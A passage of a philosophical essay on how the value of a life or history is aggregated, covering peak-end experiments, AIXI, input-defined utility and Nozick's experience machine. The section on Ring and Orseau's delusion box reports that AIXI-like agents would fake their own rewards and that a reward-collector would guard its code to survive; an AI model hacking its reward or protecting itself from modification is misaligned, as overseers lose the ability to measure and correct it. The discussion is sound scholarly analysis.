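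The ordinary discounted sum is the special case in which γ is the same for every event. If γ varies, one event can reduce the weight of everything after it, and an event with γ = 0 reduces that weight to zero. Bowling and colleagues let γ vary because a single fixed discount factor cannot represent every preference that we might consider rational. They also show that if γ may exceed 1, the fifth axiom amounts to the condition that putting the same event before two lotteries never changes how they compare, which is Koopmans's stationarity applied to lotteries.

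Someone who wants variety violates this condition. Suppose she wants to spend one free evening at a concert and another at a play, in either order. After a concert she would rather see a play, and after a play she would rather hear a concert, so no fixed rewards for concerts and plays can represent her preferences. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that some tasks, like hers, cannot be expressed by any reward that depends only on the agent's latest experience. It also gives an efficient procedure for determining whether a task can be expressed this way and constructing a reward if it can. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that the theorem also relies on completeness, so rewards cannot represent a goal that leaves some options incomparable.

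### Adding up experience

Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, add up feelings, whereas Koopmans's periods contain consumption. They distinguish decision utility, which is the weight an outcome has in someone's choices, from experienced utility, which is how good or bad it feels. In their example, a man with severe amnesia has two toasters, and one gives him an electric shock whenever he takes out his toast. He never remembers the shock, so each morning he is indifferent between the toasters. They have the same decision utility for him but very different experienced utilities.

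Their basic quantity is instant utility, which measures how a moment feels as the person reports it at the time. They propose three axioms for the total utility of a stretch of experience:

- Adding a stretch that feels neutral throughout leaves the total unchanged.
- Making a moment feel better never lowers the total.
- Replacing one stretch with another that has a higher total raises the total of the whole.

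These axioms hold if and only if total utility ranks experiences by the area under a curve whose height at each moment is the instant utility, possibly rescaled, with zero for a neutral feeling. No rescaling is needed if we can also compare differences in feeling, so that going from 2 to 3 is as big an improvement as going from 6 to 7.

The axiom about replacement matters most, because it implies separability. It also makes order irrelevant. Suppose a pleasant morning is as good as two hours at some fixed level of pleasure, and a pleasant evening is as good as three hours at that level. If we replace each with its equivalent, the morning and evening together are as good as five hours at that level, whichever comes first. Kahneman and colleagues also don't discount later moments. They say that discounting belongs to decisions made at a particular date, when immediate outcomes carry more weight,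 and that we can add up how a life felt without judging it from any particular date.

They accept that separability would be unreasonable for activities. Whether someone would rather spend the afternoon on a strenuous walk or with a book depends on whether she spent the morning playing tennis or sitting at a computer. They answer that a tired person enjoys the walk less, and the instant utility of the walk already reflects this. The past therefore affects the value of a moment only through how the moment feels.

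This works only if the measurements capture everything relevant. *Back to Bentham?* assumes that the scale of feeling stays constant, but concedes that this is likely to fail when we compare a person's experiences as a baby and as an adult. *Back to Kahneman* adds that it may be hard to find stretches of life that can be measured completely and are independent of the stretches they are combined with. Mitrouchev (2023), in *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, raises philosophical problems with separability and with treating time neutrally. Kahneman and colleagues recommend the sum only where a separate value judgement has made experience the relevant standard.

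### Two lives in opposite order

Suppose two lives each last five decades. The decades of the first are worth 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the second has the same decades in reverse order.

| How the values are combined | Rising life | Falling life |
|---|---|---|
| Add them with equal weights | 15 | 15 |
| Discount each decade by a tenth (δ = 0.9) | 11.4 | 13.1 |
| Give each decade a tenth more weight than the last (δ = 1.1) | 19.5 | 17.2 |
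| Add 2 for every improvement and take off 2 for every decline | 23 | 7 |

Many people prefer a life that gets better to one that gets worse, even when the undiscounted sum of value is the same in both. Ordinary discounting favours the life that gets worse. A discount factor above 1 favours the one that gets better, but it also implies that someone should give up a whole unit of value in her first decade to gain 0.7 in her last. A person can prefer an improving life without wanting to postpone good things at a loss.

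The rule in the bottom row represents a preference for improvement as such. It violates separability, because which first decade she should want depends on the second. In a life of two decades, for example, the first could be worth 4 or 2. If the second is worth 5, the better start scores 11 and the worse start scores 9. If the second is worth 3, the better start leads to a decline and scores 5, while the worse start leads to an improvement and scores 7.

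We can still write her utility as a sum. As Bowling and colleagues observe, we can define the reward for an event as the amount by which it changes the utility of the history so far. If the history up to now is h and the event t comes next,

r(t; h) = u(h, t) − u(h)

Each reward is the utility added since the previous one, so the rewards always add up to the utility of the whole history. The decades of the rising life now receive 1, 4, 5, 6 and 7, which add up to 23. The decades of the falling life receive 5, 2, 1, 0 and −1, which add up to 7.

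But the third decade, which is worth 3 by itself in both lives, now contributes 5 in one and 1 in the other, so the decades are no longer valued separately. The method works for every utility function, so it cannot be evidence that a life's value is additive. To calculate the rewards, an agent may have to remember everything that has happened to it. For the preference in the table, it has to remember only the previous decade, and we could restore an ordinary reward by including that decade in the description of the present one. For other preferences, it has to remember more, up to the whole history.

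Kahneman and colleagues allow that a tiring morning can spoil an afternoon walk, but they can measure how the walk feels without deciding how valuable the day was. The rewards of 5 and 1 for the third decade are instead derived from the value of the whole life, and one person could receive 5 and another 1 even if their third decades felt exactly the same.

### How people judge past experiences

Psychologists have tested whether people's evaluations of their own experiences behave like a sum. In a 1993 study, people watched sixteen short plotless films, half of them pleasant, such as views of a coral reef, and half unpleasant, such as an amputation. Each film had two versions, one lasting about 45 seconds and the other about two minutes. The viewers moved a sliding knob to show how they felt as they watched, and afterwards rated each film as a whole. The average of their feelings at the most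 intense moment and at the end predicted these ratings best, with a correlation of 0.77 for pleasant films and 0.69 for unpleasant ones. With that average held fixed, the correlation between ratings and length was 0.06 for pleasant films and −0.02 for unpleasant ones.

Psychologists call the first result the peak-end rule and the second duration neglect. Together they imply that extending a painful experience with milder pain can make it seem better.

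The 1993 cold-water experiment tested this on 32 people. In the short trial, each participant kept a hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In the long trial, the participant did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for another 30 seconds while the experimenters secretly warmed the water to 15°C. Half the participants had the short trial first. After both trials, the experimenters told the participants they would have to repeat one and let them choose which.

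Overall, 69 per cent chose the long trial. Of the 21 people whose pain had clearly fallen during the extra half-minute, 17 chose it, compared with five of the 11 whose pain had not. On a scale from 0 to 14, the average pain of the group of 21 was 8.5 after 60 seconds and 4.4 after 90. If we take 8.5 as the peak, the peak-end average is 8.5 for the short trial and about 6.5 for the long one, although the long trial contains all the pain of the short one and more. In a repetition with 37 new people who did not have to report their pain as they felt it, 65 per cent chose the long trial.

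In a 1996 study, Donald Redelmeier, a physician, and Daniel Kahneman found the same pattern in patients having a colonoscopy at a Toronto hospital. Patients reported their discomfort every minute and later rated the total pain. The procedures lasted 23 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 13 minutes. The ratings had a correlation of 0.67 with the peak-end average and 0.03 with duration. Redelmeier and Kahneman then ran a randomised trial with 682 patients, reported in full in 2003. For half the patients, the doctors left the instrument in place for about a minute after the examination. The extra minute was uncomfortable, but for many patients it was less painful than what came just before. The half who had the extra minute gave the whole procedure significantly better ratings.

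These experiments used brief episodes that people underwent passively, and none mixed pleasure with pain. *End Effects of Rated Life Quality*, a 2001 paper by Ed Diener, Derrick Wirtz and Shigehiro Oishi, reported three studies of how people judge entire lives. Participants read short descriptions of lives and rated how desirable they were. They rated a wonderful life that ended suddenly above the same life with some mildly pleasant years added. The psychologists named this the James Dean effect, after the film star who died at 24. Participants also rated a terrible life as more desirable if it had extra years that were only moderately bad. In both cases they neglected duration and gave heavy weight to how the life ended.

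Later work supports the basic finding. *All’s well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) combined the available studies and found a large peak-end effect that held up under different conditions. The effect was stronger than those of an experience’s duration, its beginning, and whether it was getting better or worse. People who seem to favour a rising life may therefore be responding partly to its good ending.

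### Is neglecting duration a mistake?

Most participants in the cold-water experiment correctly recalled how long the trials had lasted when the experimenters asked. They had not enjoyed the extra half-minute, and all of them pulled their hands out quickly as soon as they were allowed to. Nor had they chosen the long trial for the relief afterwards, since the relief was stronger after the short one.

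In other studies, people judged imaginary trials from descriptions of the pain over time. When they saw the short and long versions together, they almost always chose the short one. When they judged descriptions one at a time, most followed the peak-end rule. Kahneman and colleagues conclude that people represent an episode by something like a typical moment, built from the peak, the end and a few other points, and that this representation leaves out duration even when they know it. So the participants made a mistake by their own standards, because they remembered the duration but didn't use it, and would have preferred less pain if they had compared the trials directly.

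The mistake could be harmful over longer periods. Suppose an hour of pleasure at a level of 6 leads to four hours of discomfort at −1. The total is 2, so the pleasure is worth having. If the discomfort lasts eight hours, the total is −2. Someone who neglects duration sees no difference between four hours of discomfort and eight. Kahneman and colleagues suspect that this is why some addicts do not regret their addiction.

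Even so, the doctors in the colonoscopy trial did not necessarily make their patients worse off. Memories affect how people later feel and act, and the trial was meant to test whether a less unpleasant memory would make patients more willing to have another colonoscopy if they needed one. Suppose the extra minute adds 2 units of discomfort and the milder memory later spares the patient ten minutes of dread at 1 unit a minute. The sum over her whole life is then 8 units higher with the extra minute. But the sum does not count a better memory as a benefit if it never affects how she feels or what she does.

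It is harder to call the judgements about lives mistaken, because the question is less clear. Suppose someone lives forty years at a level of 9 and then five more at 6. The extra years raise the total from 360 to 390 but lower the average from 9 to about 8.7. People who took the question to be how good the life was overall might reasonably report something like an average, just as a critic may say that a film would have been better if it were shorter. Averaging also explains why people judge that adding moderately bad years improves a terrible life, but it doesn't explain why endings count for so much.

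The average is much less attractive as a guide to choice. A happy woman of seventy who followed it would avoid five pleasant years because her earlier years had been happier. I doubt that many of the people who rated the shorter life higher would do the same. How people rate someone else's completed life is weak evidence of how they would choose between longer and shorter lives of their own. Asking them to compare such lives side by side would be a better test.

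### Velleman on the shape of a life

A preference for the rising life could survive such a test. The philosopher David Velleman argued in 1991 that the preference is reasonable, and that a life's value is not the sum of how well the person was doing at each moment. On his view, the relations between events matter, because a later event can change what an earlier one contributes to the life. He did not think that later years count for more.

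Velleman compares two lives. In one, a person spends ten unhappy years in a marriage that ends in divorce, then marries someone else and is happy. In the other, the couple learn from the same ten unhappy years and become happy together. Velleman thinks the second life is better, even if the person was doing equally well at each corresponding moment, because the bad years contributed to the later happiness instead of being wasted. If he is right, there may be no way to calculate the value of a life from the well-being in its separate moments.

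A hedonist, who thinks that only pleasure and pain matter, can reply that the two lives would not feel the same. Someone may look back on the bad years of her marriage with pride if she saved it, and with regret if she divorced. Similarly, hope makes the bad years of a rising life easier, while a person whose life is in decline may spend her last decade missing what she has lost. If we include all these feelings in the values of the moments, the rising life can have the higher total without any bonus for its shape. On this view, people who think they are comparing the same moments in a different order are in fact imagining different moments.

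This explains many ordinary judgements well, but we can construct cases where it does not apply. Suppose the mathematician spends four years on a method that fails and proves the conjecture in her tenth year. In one history, an idea from the failed method makes the proof work. In the other, the proof uses nothing from those four years, but she misremembers where the idea came from and believes it came from the failed method. Every moment feels the same to her in both histories. If she still prefers the first, the reason cannot be how the order made her feel.

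The hedonist can answer that she shouldn't care about the difference, but this assumes that only experience counts. Someone who rejects that assumption may still try to keep the sum by giving a higher value to the four early years or to the year of the proof. Either way, the value of one period depends on what happened in another.

Additivity is therefore easier to defend for a hedonist than for most other people. A feeling occurs at a particular moment, whatever caused it, but many other things people care about depend on how events at different times are related. Suppose a woman thinks giving a friend £50 on Friday is 1 unit better than not giving it if she has made no promise, but 8 units better if she promised him the money on Monday. Adding a value for Monday to a separate value for Friday can't produce both differences, because the value of paying him on Friday depends on what she told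 him on Monday.

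## The case for defining value on sensory inputs

People can care about events they never learn of. In history M, the mathematician never learns of the flaw in her proof, but she still assigns M a utility of 1 and history P, in which the proof is real, a utility of 12. Some theorists, however, think a utility function should give the same number to histories that the agent could never tell apart.

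On this view, value should depend only on sensory inputs, meaning everything that reaches the agent from outside. A utility function of this kind is called input-defined. De Blanc (2009), in *The Domain of Your Utility Function*, calls it perception-determined and gives pleasure minus pain as an example. The number of living humans does not qualify, because people are born and die without the agent noticing. An input-defined function need not concern pleasure, though. Someone could want only as many paperclips as possible in her field of vision, whether or not they were real.

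### What an observer can record

Behaviourists held that psychology should deal only with what an observer can check, namely the stimuli that reach a creature and its responses. An experimenter can record that a rat saw a light and pressed a lever, but not what the rat hoped for. Economists who favour revealed preference similarly describe wants in terms of choices. When the economist David Friedman says that an apple has more utility for him than an orange, he means that he will take the apple, given the choice.

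By this standard, the difference between P and M seems meaningless, because the mathematician receives the same inputs in both and then makes the same choices. Nobody who watched her for the rest of her life could tell from her behaviour which history she was in, so a strict behaviourist will conclude that the gap between 12 and 1 doesn't measure anything.

Another argument concerns the agent herself. Suppose we knew the complete state of the mathematician's mind. Learning whether her proof was correct would not help us predict what she will do next. In the language of probability, her mind screens off the world from her decisions:

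P(decision | mind, world) = P(decision | mind)

The world can affect a person's choices only by affecting her mind, and it can do that only through her sensory inputs. So, according to this argument, when she chooses between two futures she can only be comparing what she expects to experience in each. A soldier who dies to save her comrades must therefore expect enough satisfaction in her last moments to outweigh the rest of the life she gives up.

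De Blanc sets out this argument to reject it. He thinks it is psychologically unrealistic for anyone to feel a lifetime's worth of satisfaction in a few moments. He suspects that brains register joy in something like tally marks rather than digits, so they cannot count very high, though he admits he has no good reference for this. But a defender of input-defined utility can drop the claim about satisfaction and say that the soldier prefers a short sequence of inputs that includes saving her comrades to a long one that includes abandoning them, regardless of how either would feel.

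### AIXI and the appeal of inputs to theorists

Input-defined utility also makes the mathematics easier. An agent can apply a function of its inputs directly, but to apply a function of the world, it must first work out what the world is like. A commenter on de Blanc's post said that theorists who assume input-defined utility usually do so to prove theorems, not because they are confused about what people can want.

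One of the commenter's examples is the work of Marcus Hutter, whose ideal learner AIXI maximises its total reward. AIXI interacts with its environment in cycles. In cycle k, it performs an act aₖ and then receives an observation oₖ, such as a camera image, together with a reward rₖ, which is a number. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes its rule for choosing an act in one line:

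aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] · Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

The last sum covers every program q for which U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ.

| Part of the formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| m | The last cycle of the agent's life |
| rₖ + … + rₘ | The total reward from now until the end |
| q | A program that might be generating the agent's inputs |
| U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ | A universal computer U, running q on the agent's acts, outputs exactly these observations and rewards |
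| 2^(−ℓ(q)) | The weight of q, where ℓ(q) is its length in bits, so that simpler environments count for more |
| Σ over oₖrₖ, and so on | Add up the results for every input that might come next |
| max over aₖ, and so on | Assume the best act at that point |
| arg max | Take the act that achieves the highest total |

Suppose only two programs fit everything the agent has perceived so far, one 10 bits long and the other 12. Their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/4,096, so AIXI treats the shorter one as four times as likely and gives it a probability of 0.8. If the next input contradicts the shorter program, AIXI discards it and relies on the longer one. AIXI learns only by discarding programs in this way. The alternating sums and maxima perform backward induction.

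Hutter argues that AIXI is optimal in several senses. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) states one of them precisely. No other agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI when we average over all computable environments using AIXI's own weights. Another agent may still do better in a particular environment.

The rewards in square brackets are the agent's entire utility function. A program q may describe a whole universe, but AIXI uses it only to predict inputs. In principle, the formula could score what happens inside q instead, but that would be harder to specify. A reward always arrives in the same form, whatever program produces it, so one instruction ("add up the rewards") works for every program. An instruction to check whether somebody has proved a conjecture would have to work for programs that represent mathematicians and proofs in completely different ways, or not at all. This seems to be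 the best practical argument for defining utility on inputs.

The computability argument applies only to the utility function. Adding up AIXI's rewards is easy, but no program can calculate all the weights that AIXI gives to possible futures. Hutter describes AIXI as only limit-computable, which roughly means that a program could keep improving its estimate of the right act but could never establish that the estimate was final. Defining utility on inputs also doesn't guarantee that the utility function is computable. Demski's agent, whose utility depends on whether it ever pushes a button, would face the same difficulty if its utility depended instead on whether it ever saw a red light.

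### Forecasts inside the mind

De Blanc accepts that the mind screens off the world, but denies that anything follows about what people can value. An agent making a decision imagines several futures, each containing a version of herself with her own experiences, along with everything else she has imagined. The whole calculation takes place in her mind now, but it can use any part of the forecast, not only the parts that describe her mind later. She could rank the futures by how many people in them have ice cream cones, and her preferences would satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.

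The mathematician can give M a 1 today because she is imagining it from outside and knows about the error, which she included in the scenario herself. The woman she imagines in M does not know about it.

A commenter replied to de Blanc that this freedom is smaller than it looks, because every utility function of the world that an agent can calculate is also a function of its perceptions. An agent has access only to its inputs, if we count awareness of its own internal state as a kind of sensing, so it must reconstruct the world from those inputs before applying a utility function to it. A rule that does both is itself a rule for scoring inputs.

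### Two functions that rank strategies alike

The commenter is nearly right, and a short derivation shows where the claim holds. Let x be the complete record of what the mathematician does and perceives in her life. Give each record the average utility of the histories that are compatible with it, weighted by their probabilities:

V(x) = Σₕ P(h | x) · u(h)

If she scores records with V instead of scoring histories with u, the expected value of a strategy s is

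Σₓ P(x | s) · V(x) = Σₓ Σₕ P(x | s) · P(h | x) · u(h) = Σₕ P(h | s) · u(h)

The expression on the right is the ordinary expected utility. So with a fixed prior, every strategy has the same value under both functions, and she will make the same choices whichever she uses.

P and M produce the same record, in which she works for ten years and ends up believing she has a proof. Their probabilities are 0.2 and 0.1, so given that record, the proof is correct with probability 2/3. The value of the record is

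V = (2/3) × 12 + (1/3) × 1 = 8⅓

The attempt that never stops produces this record with probability 0.3 and otherwise ends in failure, so its expected value is 0.3 × 8⅓ = 2.5, as before. The plan to stop if there is no promising sign adds a 0.6 chance of S, which is worth 1.5, so its expected value is again 2.5 + 0.6 × 1.5 = 3.4.

The last step of the derivation assumes that once we know everything she did and perceived, knowing her strategy gives us no further information about the rest of the history. This holds for conjectures, but it can fail if a predictor reads her plans and secretly gives money to a stranger because of what she would have done in a situation that never arose. Whether the stranger gets the money then depends on her strategy, but the gift doesn't show up in anything she did or perceived.

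So the behaviourist can use a utility function that mentions only inputs and acts without changing how strategies are ranked. Many of the theorems also still hold. Wyeth and Hutter's results on optimal strategies allow utility to depend on acts as well as inputs. They also show that a program can approximate the best achievable value from below, with estimates that never need lowering. This result requires that the utility function be continuous, non-negative and approximable from below by a program, and that the agent assume the worst about any missing probability.

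But V does not show that the mathematician wants certain inputs. The figure of 8⅓ comes from her desire for a correct proof and from how often she thinks apparent proofs are wrong. Suppose a colleague wants exactly the same things but thinks mistaken proofs are as common as correct ones. For him, the same record is worth (12 + 1)/2 = 6.5. If we knew only the values of the records, we would say that the two want different things, when they actually disagree about how reliable apparent proofs are.

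### A device that fakes a proof

V depends on acts as well as inputs. The claim that inputs alone are enough is much stronger. Suppose a device has stood in the mathematician's office since she was appointed. If she switches it on, it will supply exactly the inputs she would have had in P or M. It will seem to her that she works for ten years, finds a proof and receives congratulations. She does not feel herself press the switch, and the device removes any memory of it. The conjecture remains unproved. For her this history is as good as M, so she gives it a 1.

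| Option | Value on inputs alone | V, which includes her acts |
|---|---|---|
| Switch on the device | 8⅓ | 1 |
| Research, and stop after two years if there is no sign | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Teach from the start | 2 | 2 |

An agent that scores only inputs values the device at 8⅓, because those inputs were worth 8⅓ when research produced them. It therefore switches the device on. An agent that uses V can take into account that it switched the device on, so it knows the later inputs are not evidence of a proof.

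We cannot repair the first agent by choosing a different number for those inputs. If the other numbers stay the same, she will prefer teaching to the device only if the apparent proof scores less than 2, and starting the research to teaching only if the apparent proof scores more than about 3.7, since 0.3 × 3.7 + 0.6 × 1.5 is about 2. No number meets both conditions, because what an input is worth to her depends on how she came to receive it.

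The problem arises only when an act leaves no trace in the inputs. If she could feel the switch under her finger, an input-defined function could give a low score to every sequence containing that feeling. The commenter's internal sensors would serve the same purpose if they were reliable, but a device that can fake ten years of mathematics can presumably fake a memory too. When she is deciding, she knows what she is about to do without trusting a later record of it.

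Scoring such sequences low also describes her wants poorly. A description in terms of inputs would need separate exceptions for the switch, a pill with the same effect and a hypnotist. If we say instead that she wants to prove the conjecture, that covers all three, and we can use it to predict how she will respond to a device nobody has thought of yet. The behaviourist can also observe her refusing the device. His own rule allows choices as evidence, and this choice is hard to explain if she cares only about inputs.

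V protects her only against deceptions that she can foresee. If she doesn't know what the device does and believes it helps people think, V will give it a high score.

### Four agents and a delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) ask what several AIXI-like agents would do with a similar device. Their "delusion box" is any mechanism that lets an agent change its inputs before receiving them. With each action, the agent both programs the box and acts in the world beyond it. At first, the box passes everything through unchanged.

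An agent that collects rewards will program the box to give it the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Suppose it expects an average of 0.5 without the box, and believes with probability p that the box exists. Using the box is then worth more than p, and not using it is worth less than 0.5p + (1 − p). So the agent will use the box once p exceeds 2/3, if not earlier.

An agent with a goal does the same if its observations alone determine whether it has reached the goal. In Ring and Orseau's version, each step of delay halves the value of success. Suppose it would take ten steps to reach the goal in the world, but the box could display the right observations in three. The agent would try to use the box even if it thought the box had only a 1 in 100 chance of existing. An agent that wants to predict its next input correctly also uses the box, and programs it to show something predictable.

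The exception is an agent that wants to learn about its environment. It prefers inputs that rule out as many hypotheses as possible, and it learns little from a display it programmed itself. Ring and Orseau conclude that the optimal version of this agent, which already knows its true environment, "will not consistently use" the box. They expect a version that is still learning to behave similarly. They argue for all these claims but do not prove them.

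The scores of the reward-collector and the goal-seeker depend only on what they observe. The knowledge-seeker's score also depends on its acts, because what it did beforehand, including how it programmed the box, affects which hypotheses an observation rules out. This fits the mathematician's case. But the predictor's forecasts take its acts into account too, yet it still uses the box because it wants only correct forecasts. Letting utility depend on acts allows an agent to refuse a delusion, but whether it does depends on what it wants.

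Hutter thinks that AIXI would probably not take "drugs" (hack its reward system), because it would then die and its long-term reward would be small. This is a reason to avoid dangerous drugs but not safe ones. Ring and Orseau also consider environments that can rewrite the agent's code. They argue that under reasonable circumstances the reward-collecting agent then behaves like one that only wants to survive, because it has to protect its code to keep giving itself maximum reward.

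### The experience machine

Ring and Orseau compare the reward-collector to a human drug user, though the agent keeps its ability to reason. Philosophers had been asking since the 1970s whether people would make the same choice. In 1974 Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give its user any experience she wanted, such as that of writing a great poem or being in love. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* compares two versions of his story. In the 1974 version, the user plugs in for two years at a time, while in the 1989 version she plugs in for life and forgets that she has done so. Friendly beings from another galaxy offer the machine to everyone, so she need not stay behind to help others.

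An agent that cared only about how pleasant its inputs were would plug into an experience machine, but most people say they would not. For decades, philosophers treated this as a decisive objection to hedonism about well-being. But the fact that most people prefer reality does not entail that reality is good for them, just as the fact that most people want wealth does not make it a mistake to live without it. The objection is stronger as an argument that the best explanation for people's preference is that reality is valuable.

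The expected-utility model takes a person's wants as they are, so it doesn't have to settle whether reality is good for her. If she prefers reality for its own sake, a utility function defined on sensory inputs misdescribes her. The case for such a function therefore depends on why people refuse the experience machine.

Dan Weijers surveyed four classes of first-year students in August 2012, two in philosophy and two in marketing, for *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013). Each student read one of seven scenarios. Of the 79 who read Nozick's 1974 scenario, 66 (84 per cent) chose reality over the machine. Hindriks and Douven tested a shorter version in 2018, and according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 71 per cent chose reality.

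Of the students in Weijers's study who refused the machine, 34 per cent gave reasons that conflicted with the terms of the story, such as a fear that the machine would break down. Another 9 per cent said that coming out every two years would be depressing, a reason a hedonist could share. If we leave out the 34 per cent but keep everyone who accepted the machine, about 44 of the remaining 57 students, or 77 per cent, still refused. Misunderstanding therefore explains only a small part of the majority for reality, unless the others misunderstood in ways they did not mention.

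### What status quo bias explains

A more serious worry is that people may turn the machine down because they don't want to leave the lives they know, rather than because they don't want to live in an illusion. Weijers, in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, argued that the best explanation of their refusal is status quo bias, an inappropriate preference for things to stay as they are.

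The philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested this by reversing the story. In his scenario, as The Chronicle of Higher Education describes it, a man comes to the reader's door, tells her that her whole life so far has been a computer program, and asks whether she wants to be unplugged. If people wanted above all to be in touch with reality, most should say yes.

De Brigard's student participants often chose to stay in the machine. In one version, their real lives would be worse than the ones they knew, and only three of 24 chose reality. Weijers contrasts this with the 84 per cent who chose reality in Nozick's scenario, but warns that the samples and conditions differed too much to show how much of the gap was due to a preference for the status quo. Preferring a pleasant illusion to a miserable reality also shows only that living in reality doesn't outweigh everything else. In another version,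 their real lives would be different but not worse, and 59 per cent preferred to stay in the machine. Basil Smith tried a similar scenario in 2011 on a more varied group from two countries, and 71 per cent preferred to stay.

Smith also criticised De Brigard's experiments for using small groups and giving little information about the procedure. More importantly, people who left the machine would lose all the relationships they had built up. Someone who stays because she doesn't want to lose her friends may have no bias towards the status quo. But those friends were part of the program, so staying for their sake is an odd choice for someone who cares only about real friendship. Perhaps some people stop caring whether a relationship is real once they have lived in it for long enough.

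Weijers tried to remove the biases one at a time. Rewording the offer to raise fewer irrelevant worries reduced the share choosing reality by 16 percentage points. Asking students to decide for a stranger called Boris instead of themselves reduced it by another 12. It fell by a further 12 when Boris had already lived both in the machine and outside it, so that neither life was the status quo. After all three changes, about 44 per cent still chose reality. An earlier test at Victoria University of Wellington found a similar status quo effect. In that test, 75 of 124 students thought Boris should choose the machine when neither life was the status quo, compared with 45 of 93 when reality was.

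So in these experiments the status quo itself accounts for about 12 points of a 40-point fall. Deciding for a stranger may have removed some bias too, but it also removed a relevant consideration, since a student thinking about her own life would be leaving her parents and friends, and Boris's family means nothing to her. Löhr, in *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, likewise reports that some people who refuse the machine would advise a stranger to enter it for good. He also presents evidence that professional philosophers are no more immune to these biases than anyone else.

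Weijers concludes that his final scenario gives no strong evidence for or against the view that only mental states matter to well-being. That seems right about well-being, but the results count against input-defined utility as a general account of what people want. More than two in five students thought reality the better choice, even though experiences in the machine were "vastly more enjoyable". The students who chose the machine may also have cared about things other than experience. A student who would give up up to 3 units of pleasure to live in reality will still choose the machine if it offers 5 more units than reality does. To find out whether someone cares about reality at all, we have to offer her two lives that feel equally good.

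De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, says that people may refuse to enter Nozick's experience machine because they dislike risk, and points out that users of virtual worlds such as Second Life find meaning there. But Second Life users meet other real people, and someone in the machine would not.

### The sick friend

Another commenter on de Blanc's post describes a case in which the status quo favours neither option. Your best friend is dying, and you can choose one of two pills. If he takes pill A, he recovers, but the pill makes you believe for the rest of your life that he died, and you never meet him again. If you take pill B, he dies, but you believe that he has recovered and moved to another planet, and you sometimes hallucinate pleasant conversations with him.

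Pill B gives you the better inputs, but the commenter expects you to choose pill A. This is a guess, since nobody seems to have put the case to a large sample. The case avoids two of the difficulties with Nozick's machine, because your life changes whichever pill you choose and you don't have to imagine abandoning everyone you know. It also brings in a moral duty to save your friend. That duty would spoil it as a test of what is good for you, but not as a test of what you want, since a utility function includes moral commitments.

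A hedonist could say that you choose pill A because the thought of betraying your friend is painful while you are choosing. This may be part of the explanation, since people do avoid immediate distress at a long-term cost, as when they put off going to the dentist. But the distress of choosing B would last only until the pill worked, while the grief after A would last for years. If you would still choose A after considering this carefully, the simpler explanation is that you want your friend to live.

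Real choices are harder to attribute to a failure of imagination than choices in thought experiments. Friedman recalls a friend who knew he was dying and spent much of his last few months putting a cluttered house in order for his wife and daughters. Most of the benefit would come after he died, when he could no longer perceive it. He may have taken some comfort from the thought of it, but he could have had many of the same thoughts without tidying the house.

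## Goals that cannot be realised

The dying man who put his house in order for his wife and daughters would not live to see them enjoy it, but his goal was attainable. In some world histories the family lives more easily after his death because of what he did, and a utility function over histories can rank these above the rest. Other goals fit the model less well because no possible history fulfils them. Geometers tried for some two thousand years to square the circle, and reformers have given their lives to the idea of a perfectly just society. If such a goal can organise a person's life, a theory that represents her by her ranking of possible histories ought to account for it.

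### Which goals are out of reach?

| Goal | Does any possible history fulfil it? | Can someone get closer to it? |
|---|---|---|
| Square the circle | No, for logical reasons | Geometers can draw near misses |
| Build an engine that turns all its heat into work | No, for physical reasons | Yes, and the engine's efficiency measures how close it is |
| Know everything, or create a perfectly just society | No, because of human limits | Yes, but people disagree about what counts as closer |
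| Write a proof in which nobody will ever find a mistake | Yes, but nobody can ever confirm it | Yes, by checking |
| Have a student finish the work after one's death | Yes, but one will not be there to see it | Yes, by leaving good notes |

To square the circle is to draw, using only a compass and a straightedge, a square with exactly the same area as a given circle. In 1882 Ferdinand von Lindemann proved that this is impossible. Geometers can draw squares whose areas are off by less than one part in a million, but someone who wants the exact construction won't count these as partial successes. So whether a person can get closer to an unreachable goal depends on what she wants as well as on why she can't reach it.

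The last two goals in the table are attainable, though people often group them with the others. Suppose the mathematician can spend the last months of her life putting her notes in order, which would raise from 0.1 to 0.3 the chance that a student completes her proof after she dies. If she scores a history with the student's proof 6 higher than an otherwise identical history without it, the work adds 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 to her expected utility. She should do it unless she has a better use for those months. A sum of her experiences ends when she dies, so it counts only the hope she feels while she writes. A sum over moments can also give a high value to the year in which the student succeeds.

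Cíntora (1999), in *Critical Comments on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Aims*, gives the example of a Soviet dissident in the 1950s who knew that political freedom was practically impossible. For a dissident who died in 1980, this goal was out of reach in his lifetime and seemed very unlikely to be achieved after his death. But some possible histories fulfilled it, and it was achieved at least in part when the Soviet Union ended in 1991.

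Larry Laudan, the philosopher of science whom Cíntora criticises, calls a goal "epistemically utopian" if the people who pursue it have no criterion for telling when they have reached it. He thinks such goals cannot help anyone choose between means. Because he counts truth among them, he concludes that it is an irrational aim for science.

The mathematician's case suggests otherwise. Suppose a slower way of working would raise her chance of a proof from 0.2 to 0.22 and lower her chance of an undetected mistake from 0.1 to 0.02. Her expected utility would rise from 2.5 to 0.22 × 12 + 0.02 × 1 = 2.66, so she should work more slowly. If she cared only about believing she had a proof, and so scored the mistaken proof (M) at 12 as well, the slower method would lower her expected utility from 3.6 to 2.88. Her wish for a real proof therefore affects which method she should use, although she will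 never be certain which history she is in. Cíntora points out that Laudan does not make clear whether his criterion has to be infallible, but in this case fallible evidence is enough.

### A number that changes nothing

Suppose a colleague now shows that the conjecture has no proof. The probability of P falls to zero. So does the probability of M, because the mathematician would know that any apparent proof contained an error. If she carries on, she is certain to end up with F. The attempt is therefore worth 0, while teaching is still worth 2.

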